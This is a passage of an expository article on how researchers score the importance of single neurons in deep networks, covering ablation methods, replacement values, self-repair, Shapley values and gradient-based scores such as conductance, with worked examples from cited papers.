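# Measuring the importance of single neurons in deep networks

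## What a neuron importance score measures

A neuron importance score measures how much one neuron matters to what a trained network does. There are many ways to compute it. Researchers can remove the neuron and measure the change in the network's output, estimate that change from gradients, or calculate how much the neuron's output reveals about the correct answer. These methods often rank the same neurons differently, partly because they measure different things that are all called importance.

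### What one neuron computes

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and the bias. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.3 has an activation of 0.3 for the inputs 2 and 1. For the inputs 2 and 2, the total is −0.7, so the activation is 0.

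Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. Importance scores concern the neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the network's input and its final output. These neurons are easy to count in a fully connected network, where each neuron has a weight for every activation in the previous layer. For example, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ten outputs, so there were 200 neurons to score.

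In convolutional networks, which mostly handle images, a filter is a set of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This produces a grid of activations called a feature map, or channel. Researchers usually count the filter as one neuron. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) remove the entire feature map when they remove a "unit" from a convolutional network, and average over the map when they need a single activation value per image.

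Transformers, the networks behind current language models, handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers for each token. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector into a longer list, applies a nonlinearity, and projects the result back to the original size. The MLP activations are the numbers in the longer list after the nonlinearity, and a neuron is one coordinate of that list. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) counts 8,960 neurons per layer and 250,880 in total for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters.

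The neuron is the coordinate before the projection, and this matters a good deal. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. They found that circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from coordinates of the MLP's output. They guess that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which gives those axes a special status, whereas the projection mixes them together.

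Many recent models use a more elaborate neuron than the one in the formula above. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes how a neuron in a model such as Llama computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can either add its output vector to the running total passed from layer to layer or subtract it, depending on the context. The average activation of a very active neuron over many tokens can therefore be close to zero.

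### Four choices behind every score

The importance of neuron 115 has no definite value until the researcher chooses which output to measure, which inputs to run, what to treat as the unit, and what to substitute for a neuron that is removed.

A neuron can matter little for a network's overall accuracy and still matter a lot for its accuracy on particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter, neuron 115, that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. With equally many test images per class, overall accuracy is the average over the 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only about 0.06 points. Groups of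 neurons behave similarly. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), removing the 20 filters (out of 512 in one layer) that mattered most for ski resorts lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

With language models, the researcher has to choose which tokens to score, and a choice that looks sensible can produce a poor ranking. Mishra ranked attention heads (subunits of an attention block, each much larger than a neuron) by how much worse the model predicted certain tokens in school maths solutions when a head was removed. Scores based on the final answer's tokens contained almost no signal, because the model has usually already written the answer in its reasoning, so predicting it again is nearly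 trivial. When Mishra used these scores to choose which 40 of the 336 heads to remove from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 27.6 points lower than with a ranking based on the reasoning tokens.

The choice of inputs can also hide a neuron's importance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". On prompts that end in "an", the model's top prediction has an average probability of 0.57, and removing all six neurons changes it by 0.42 on average. An average over ordinary text would hide this effect, because the group containing these neurons passed the causal tests on only 20,339 of ten million held-out prompts, and nearly all of those it passed on ended in "an". *How Important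 Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) instead defines its score for a single input and aggregates it over a set of inputs only to describe a whole class.

The "an" neurons also show how the choice of unit affects a score. The six neurons are redundant, so removing any one of them alone does almost no damage. Scoring them separately therefore puts all six near zero, while scoring them as a group gives a higher value. Transformers involve a subtler version of this choice, because a neuron has a separate activation at every token. Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two positions as two units. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) instead averages a neuron's activation over the tokens of a text, and tests the neuron by zeroing it at every position but the first.

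When a neuron is removed, its activation has to be replaced with some number, because the next layer still needs an input. Zero is simple and commonly used, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, setting it to zero is a large change, while setting it to its average of 5 is hardly a change at all. Another option is to copy in the activation from a different input. Reports differ on how much the choice matters. Morcos and colleagues found the average more damaging than zero, while Amjad and colleagues found it slightly less damaging in a few cases. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.80 and above between the accuracy drops that the two replacements cause in neuron circuits of language models, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that activations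 from other prompts give one circuit systematically lower scores than averages do. A similar choice arises in methods that remove nothing. For example, the score of Dhamdhere and colleagues compares each input with a baseline, such as an all-black image.

For a score with every choice spelled out, take the one that Shilov and colleagues use to find candidate neurons:

score = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

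The output is log p(ŷ), the log-probability of the model's top prediction for the next token. The input is one prompt, and the measurement is taken at its last token. The unit is a single MLP activation, h. The replacement value is implicitly zero, because multiplying the activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it gives a linear estimate of how much the output would change if the activation went from h to zero. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a neuron that lowers the predicted token's log-probability scores as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

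### Three meanings of "important"

People can misunderstand each other about a neuron's importance because they want to know different things about it. One person may ask whether the output changes if the neuron is removed. Another may ask whether its activation carries information about the label, the correct answer for the input. A third may ask whether it corresponds to something people have a name for, such as snow or the past tense.

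A neuron can carry information about a network's input without affecting its output. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, half of each, and one hidden neuron has an activation of 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog. The activation fully determines the label, so the neuron's information score is one bit, the maximum for two equally likely labels. But if every weight from this neuron to the next layer is zero, setting its activation to any value leaves the network's output unchanged, so its removal score is zero.

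Trained networks show the same split. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count objects, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the count from the network's internal vectors. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the image patches that contained objects, yet transplanting the vectors for those patches from one image's run into another's flipped the predicted count. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on the same patches, but the transplants no longer changed the prediction. These experiments used whole vectors of 768 numbers, and the evidence for single neurons is less stark. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the neurons that encode a grammatical property only partly overlap with the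 neurons that the model uses for it.

To measure how well a filter matches a named concept, Bau and colleagues mark the regions of each image where the filter's activation is in its top 1% and the regions that contain a given object, then divide the area of overlap by the total area the two cover. One filter in their scene classifier matched airplanes with a score of 9.0%, although no training label mentioned airplanes. Despite this seemingly low score, a simple threshold on the same filter picked out airplane photographs in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy. A good match does not by itself show that the network depends on the neuron, but in this classifier, filters that mattered to many classes also tended to match concepts more closely.

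Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, make the same distinction for brains, where researchers long concentrated on neurons with a clear preferred stimulus and later found that neurons without one often carry much of the relevant information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that the effect of removing a component shows that it is relevant, but not what it does. They add that other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss, so the measured effect also reflects their response.

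### Comparing two rankings

Scores from different methods come in different units (accuracy points, bits, percentages of overlap), so researchers usually compare the order in which they place the neurons. The standard tool is Spearman's rank correlation. Here are five invented neurons with two scores each:

| Neuron | Accuracy lost on removal (points) | Rank | Information about the label (bits) | Rank |
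|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| B | 4.0 | 2 | 0.55 | 1 |
| C | 1.0 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| E | 0.1 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 |

For each neuron, take the difference d between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. When there are no ties, the correlation for n neurons is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four of the neurons differ by one rank and C has the same rank in both orders, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. With only five neurons, a disagreement about one of them can change ρ a lot. If the information ranking moved A from first place to last and kept B, C, D and E in order, Σd² would be 20 and ρ would be 0.

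The correlation doesn't account for the size of the gaps between scores. Removing neuron A lowers accuracy 90 times as much as removing E, but neither ranking reflects that. In a real layer with thousands of neurons whose importance is near zero, the correlation depends mostly on how the two methods order these neurons, so it can be low even when the methods agree well on the few most important ones.

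### What people want the scores for

Much of the early interest in neuron importance came from pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it can run on smaller devices. Pruning requires correctly identifying the least important neurons, using removal scores measured on the tasks the smaller network still has to do. For editing a network's output, it is the most important neurons that have to be identified correctly. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 filters that matched trees. More than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings behind the trees.

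Others want to understand or audit a model. Arora and colleagues hope that circuits will reveal reasoning steps that do not appear in a language model's output, which would help people oversee it. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) suggests looking for the neurons responsible for sensitive attributes such as gender or race in order to reduce bias. But as with the cat-and-dog neuron, finding that a neuron carries a lot of information about gender does not show that the model uses that information, so deleting the neuron may leave the bias unchanged.

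A careful researcher therefore makes the four choices, scores the neurons, and compares the ranking with one from a different kind of score. The researcher then repeats the scoring on fresh data. This step matters because Mishra found a rank correlation of only 0.059 between single-neuron scores from two halves of the same dataset. If the ranking survives, the researcher can state what it implies about the network and test that claim with an intervention whose result could prove it wrong.

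## Scoring neurons by removing them

The most direct way to find out whether a network depends on a neuron is to remove the neuron and see how the network's behavior changes. Researchers call this ablation. They run the network on an input, overwrite the neuron's activation partway through, and let the later layers run on the changed value, so the neuron is never actually deleted.

Scoring every neuron in a network takes five steps:

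1. Choose the output to measure and the inputs to measure it on.
2. Run the intact network on those inputs and record its performance.
3. Run it again, overwriting neuron i's activation with a replacement value on every input.
4. Subtract the second result from the first.
5. Restore neuron i and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next neuron.

score(i) = performance of the intact network − performance with neuron i replaced

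A positive score means that the network does worse without the neuron, and a negative score means that it does better. The weights stay fixed throughout. Retraining after each removal would take a great deal of computation, and the score would instead measure what the network could learn to do without the neuron. Even without retraining, the method needs one run over the data for each neuron, plus one with no neurons removed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mishra studied has 250,880 neurons, so it would need 250,881 runs.

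### What to put in the neuron's place

A neuron's activation on an input is its average over the dataset plus its deviation from that average. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out for attention heads, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers depend on the average, only zero ablation will show it.

A more serious problem is that the replacement can add false information as well as remove true information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the removal "deletion" and the addition "spoofing". For example, a network that sorts cats from dogs might have a neuron whose activation is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. Setting that neuron to zero on a photograph of a dog gives the next layer evidence for a cat. Spoofing also includes the abnormal states that a replacement can cause.

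Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a way to measure how far a replacement overshoots. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact, ask a language model whether each is true, and record a neuron's activation on both. Let m be the midpoint of the two activations, and let Δ be the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the statement itself. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose of

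λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation gives a dose of −2. Zero ablation is meant to remove the neuron's signal, but here it pushes the activation well below its value for the false statement. If the two activations were 2.1 and 1.9 instead, the dose would be −20.

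Mean ablation does better on average, but not for every pair. If the dataset mean is 2.3, the first pair gets a dose of 0.3, which is close to neutral. The second gets a dose of 3, which strengthens the signal the researcher wanted to remove.

The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. If its activation is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) therefore tries the neuron's most common value. For a ReLU neuron that is off most of the time, that value is zero, which may be why Morcos and colleagues found zero less damaging than the mean in their image networks. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) also uses zero, because mean ablation of neurons gave more variable results in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

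Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The neuron does sometimes take that value, but the value carries information about the wrong input and may be inconsistent with the network's other activations. Counterfactual ablation instead uses an input chosen to differ from the original only in the respect under study. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares counterfactual, mean and zero ablation on the top 0.1% of neurons for each kind of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model. Counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy the most, as expected, because its replacement values push the model towards a wrong answer. Under all three methods, removing the neurons for one kind of task hurt performance on that kind more than removing the neurons for other kinds did, which was the paper's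 main finding.

Li and Janson propose searching for the constant that does the least damage. They start from the component's average and adjust it by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, even if it is drawn at random. A random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage done by each constant it might be, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Any extra damage from another method that ignores the input must be spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no information about the input either.

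They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks rather than neurons. Counterfactual ablation, with the names swapped for random ones, served as the reference for the rankings:

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
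|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the damage under zero ablation. Zero ablation also distorted the ranking, as the correlation of 0.590 shows.

Optimal ablation requires an optimisation for every component, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that its running time becomes prohibitive as models grow. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are missing, so the researcher has to repeat the search for every combination. The method measures the least possible damage, which isn't always the quantity of interest. Somebody who plans to prune a neuron should test the value that will replace it in the pruned network. In a fully connected network this can be a nonzero constant, because the next layer's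 biases can absorb its contribution without adding computation.

### Why removing one neuron understates its role

Even with a perfect replacement value, a score of zero doesn't show that a neuron is unimportant. Other neurons may do the same job, as with the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or later layers may compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, came across self-repair by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit (the raw score) of the model's top prediction, with every other layer held at its normal value. The total effect is measured by ablating the layer and letting later layers change in response. In a 7-billion-parameter language model tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most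 prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also spoils the input of the layers after it.

When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top prediction's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups, so dropout doesn't explain the effect. The researchers warn that the more important components may be the most likely to withstand ablation, which means ablation may miss them.

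Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, and measured self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

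Some of this self-repair, possibly 30%, is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing its logits, a language model divides its running total by a measure of that total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so dividing by the smaller number amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in a 160-million-parameter model, on the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor shrank on 100% of those tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. With another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

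Ahmad and colleagues doubt that the rest is a reaction to the removal. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the correct answer's score, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, so the score is 6. Removing the first neuron takes away its 10 and also the 4 that the later neuron was subtracting, so the score falls by 6. The later neuron follows the same rule before and after the removal, even though the network appears to have repaired 4 points of the damage.

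To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carry just over half of the true-or-false verdict, and varied their strength instead of removing them. Of 81 downstream components (mostly single neurons and parts of attention heads), 68 responded to the change, and a straight line described the response well. A component that switches on only in an emergency would have stayed flat and then jumped. In 52 of the 68, the contribution moved in the opposite direction to that of the main neurons, as in the invented example. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect where they checked it. The results cover a single task, and the team chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

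The size of the distortion also depends on how large the model is. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took six models trained on the same data and removed the heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 logits to the right name's lead over the wrong one. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the lead rose by 0.05 logits. In the model with 12 billion, the lead fell by 0.38 logits, so the network offset only about a quarter of the loss. The same direct contribution would therefore get an ablation score of −0.05 in the smaller model and 0.38 in the larger one.

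A backup component gets an even more misleading score than the component it backs up. In GPT-2 small, three heads contribute heavily to naming the right person, but removing all three changes the right name's lead by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the single removals added together. They also proved that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect, so no score computed from these quantities in the intact network can distinguish them.

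To solve this, they ablate each candidate twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation and 50% for guessing. The figure dropped to 40% when they instead removed three different heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method isn't just detecting general damage to the network. The researcher must already know which heads are the main ones to use this method.

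### Removing neurons cumulatively

Cumulative ablation is a simpler way to expose duplicates. The researcher ranks the neurons by some score, removes them one at a time in that order without putting any back, and plots performance against the number removed. If the ranking is good, accuracy collapses early when the highest-ranked neurons are removed first and stays high much longer when they are removed last. Removing neurons in random order gives a baseline curve.

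Amjad and colleagues chose this method because their networks had far more neurons than they needed, so removing any single one often had a negligible effect. In an earlier experiment they cite, removing two neurons together from a digit-recognising network often did more damage than the two separate removals combined. They also averaged each curve over 35 or 50 networks with different random starting weights, which limits the influence of any one training run.

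The curve measures how good the whole removal order is, though, and gives little information about any single neuron. If neurons A and B are duplicates, accuracy stays flat when the first is removed and drops when the second is removed, so the drop is attributed to whichever neuron comes later in the order.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value removes this dependence on order by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. A neuron's Shapley value is how much performance rises, on average, when the neuron is added to those already present.

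Here are two invented pairs of neurons. Either neuron in the redundant pair can do the job alone, but the neurons in the cooperating pair only work together.

| Neurons present | Accuracy with the redundant pair | Accuracy with the cooperating pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| A only | 90 | 50 |
| B only | 90 | 50 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

In the redundant pair, removing either A or B alone leaves accuracy at 90, so both single-ablation scores are 0. The Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over the two orders in which A and B can be added. Whichever neuron is added first raises accuracy by 40, and the second adds nothing, so each neuron's Shapley value is 20.

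In the cooperating pair, removing either neuron causes a 40-point drop, so each has a single-ablation score of 40. When the neurons are added one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds 40, so each neuron's average over the two orders is again 20.

Together, the two neurons contribute 40 points in either pair. The single-ablation scores add up to 0 for the first pair and 80 for the second, whereas the Shapley values add up to 40 for both. But the Shapley values are identical for the two pairs, so they don't show whether the neurons duplicate each other or depend on each other. Anyone pruning the network needs to know this, because removing one neuron is harmless in the first pair and very damaging in the second.

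Comparing joint and single removals does separate them. The damage from removing both neurons, minus the two single damages, is 40 − 0 = 40 for the redundant pair and 40 − 80 = −40 for the cooperating one. (Information theory has formal measures of redundancy and synergy as well.)

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, worked out how to estimate these values for every filter in a large image network. Let N be the set of all n filters, and let V(S) be the network's performance when only the filters in S work normally and every other filter is stuck at its average output. The value of filter i is

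φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of filters in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with that many filters. In other words, take the average gain from adding filter i to sets of each size, then average over the sizes.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with a set of requirements (axioms) that no other formula meets:

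- The values of all the filters add up to the performance being divided. In the two-neuron examples, this is the 40 points between having neither neuron and having both.
- A filter that never changes performance, whatever set it joins, gets zero.
- Two filters that are interchangeable in every set get the same value.
- If the performance measure is the sum of two others, a filter's value is the sum of its values for those two. Hospitals that can't share patient data could each score the filters on their own patients and then combine the results.

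An exact calculation would require measuring the network's performance with every possible set of filters, and a network with 17,216 filters has 2¹⁷²¹⁶ such sets. The first of Ghorbani and Zou's three shortcuts is permutation sampling. They put the filters in a random order, remove them one by one, and record how much performance drops at each removal. They then average each filter's drops over many random orders.

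The second shortcut is truncation. Inception-v3, the main test network, stops working after losing about 10% of its filters at random. Once performance falls below a threshold, the algorithm therefore gives every remaining filter in that removal order a contribution of zero without running the network again. This saves about nine tenths of the computation.

The third treats the search for the top filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the aim is to find the best options without spending too many samples on the others. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value. To find the top 100 filters, it continues sampling only those whose interval contains the current 100th-highest value, since the others are clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain permutation sampling needed, and the values from the two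 methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

The fragility that makes truncation possible also affects what the values mean. Suppose a network fails completely once a tenth of its filters are removed, and that before then, removing one particular filter lowers performance by 40 points. That filter gets credit only in the tenth of orders where it is removed before the failure, so its value is 4. If the 40-point drop instead requires removing both of two duplicate filters, each gets credit only when both are removed before the failure and it is removed second. This happens in one order out of 200, so each has a value of 0.2. The duplicates in the two-neuron example each got half the credit, but duplicates in a large, fragile network can get almost none.

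Ghorbani and Zou's main result comes from scoring the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. They measured accuracy on 25,000 images not used in the scoring, so the ranking also holds for images other than those used to compute it.

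They also compared their ranking with one based on conductance, a gradient-based score for how much of a prediction flows through a neuron. Removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value reduced Inception-v3 to guessing, while the conductance ranking required removing about twice as many. The test suits Shapley values because they are also defined by removal, and the conductance scores for this network came from only 100 images. But the gap remained when both methods used the same 25 photographs of carousels. Removing the top 10 filters for that class lowered accuracy on carousels to 20% with Shapley values and 64% with conductance. Scoring Inception-v3 on a cluster of 100 machines took 21 hours with Shapley values and 19 with conductance.

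Removing filters with negative values can also improve a network. Ghorbani and Zou trained a network with 2,976 filters to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. On a set of faces balanced by gender and race, it classified only 54.7% of Black women correctly. They scored the filters on half of the balanced set and removed those with the most negative values. On the other half, overall accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly. Choosing filters by conductance instead gave 88.7% accuracy after 105 filters were removed, many more than with Shapley values.

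A third application shows how much a ranking depends on the chosen output. An attacker can make Inception-v3 misclassify an image by changing its pixels imperceptibly. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters by how much they helped such attacks succeed. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knows about the removal can still design a new attack that works.

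Shapley values for neurons also help to decide which parts of a network should stop learning. A network that learns several tasks in sequence tends to lose its earlier skills, which the field of continual learning tries to prevent. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) estimates the filters' values after each task, using the same three shortcuts, and freezes the weights of the top-ranked filters. Later tasks can change only the rest. Because Shapley values share credit equally between two duplicate filters, the method will tend to freeze both, although one would be enough to preserve the skill.

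They split the 1,000 image classes of ImageNet into ten tasks, and their method reached 41.3% accuracy after the last one. The next best method that stores no old images reached 38.4%. (Their comparison of resource use lists 39.4% for their own method in what appears to be the same setting, which would reduce the lead to one point.) When the network was told which task each image came from, the figures were 57.8% and 51.4%.

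A comparison on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, tests the ranking more directly, because the rival method, WSN, also freezes a subnetwork for each task but doesn't rank neurons by Shapley value. With half the network available to each task, the Shapley version reached 79.8% and WSN 64.0%. On ImageNet, the Shapley version took 47 hours to train, compared with 38 for the runner-up, and Vahedifar and colleagues expect the estimation step to become a bottleneck for very large models.

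## Estimating the effect of removal without removing every neuron

Derivatives make it possible to estimate the effect of ablating each neuron without a separate run for each one. Suppose the output rises by 3 for each unit increase in a neuron's activation. Lowering the activation from 2 to 0 should then lower the output by about 6. Deep-learning software computes these derivatives for all neurons in one backward pass, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer. For the model that Mishra studied, one ordinary run and one backward pass replace the 250,881 runs that ablation needs.

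Let M(a) be the output as a function of one neuron's activation a, with everything else about the input fixed. Let δ be the change that the ablation makes to the activation, which is −a for zero ablation. The estimate is

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ M′(a) × δ

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent line at a. It is exact if the later layers respond linearly to the neuron but can be badly wrong otherwise. Most gradient-based scores are attempts to reduce this error without losing too much speed.

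### From the gradient to conductance

The simplest score is the gradient M′(a) on its own. It ignores how active the neuron is, so a neuron with a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0.01 outranks one with a gradient of 1 and an activation of 3, even though zeroing the first would change the output by about 0.05 and zeroing the second would change it by about 3. The activation alone doesn't show whether a ReLU neuron raises or lowers the output, because it is never negative. Multiplying the gradient by the activation fixes both problems and gives the estimated drop in output under zero ablation.

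Dhamdhere and colleagues use toy networks to show where this product fails. In the saturation example, an input x gives a neuron the activation y = 2x, and the output is z = min(y, 1), which stops rising once y reaches 1. For x = 1, y is 2 and z is 1. Setting the neuron to zero would take the output from 1 to 0, but the output is flat around y = 2, so the gradient is 0 and so is the score. (The paper prints "max" where the argument needs "min". With "max", the output would keep rising and nothing would saturate.)

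In the overshoot example, y = x and z = max(y − 1, 0), so the output stays at zero until y passes 1. For x = 1.1 the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1. (The paper uses an input just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and the score is correct. The example works only just above 1.)

Internal influence deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. But the score again leaves out the change in the neuron's activation, so it can have the wrong sign. If the neuron computes y = −x and the output is z = y, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the average gradient of z with respect to y is +1.

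Conductance keeps the path and puts the change in activation back. It extends integrated gradients, a method for scoring inputs such as pixels, which multiplies each pixel's change from the baseline by its average gradient along the path. Conductance is the part of those pixel scores that flows through a given neuron:

conductance(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. To calculate the conductance, we take many small steps along the path, multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation, and add up the products. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 as y rises from 0 to 1 and 0 as y rises from 1 to 2, so the conductance is 1.

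| Score | Saturation example | Overshoot example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1.1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 |
| Actual drop when the neuron is set to zero | 1 | 0.1 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote conductance as a sum over every input pixel, which was so slow to compute that they limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that this sum equals the single integral above. Researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. In the saturation example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Each step needs its own backward pass, so a more accurate estimate takes longer.

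The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the actual input and the baseline. This resembles the Shapley value, which also divides a fixed total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the total depends only on the two ends of the path, but each neuron's share also depends on the route between them. Suppose the output is the product of two activations that both go from 0 to 1. If they rise together, each gets a score of 0.5. If the first reaches 1 before the second starts to rise, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The straight-line path from a black image is a reasonable convention, but a different path can rank the neurons differently.

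### Agreement with ablation

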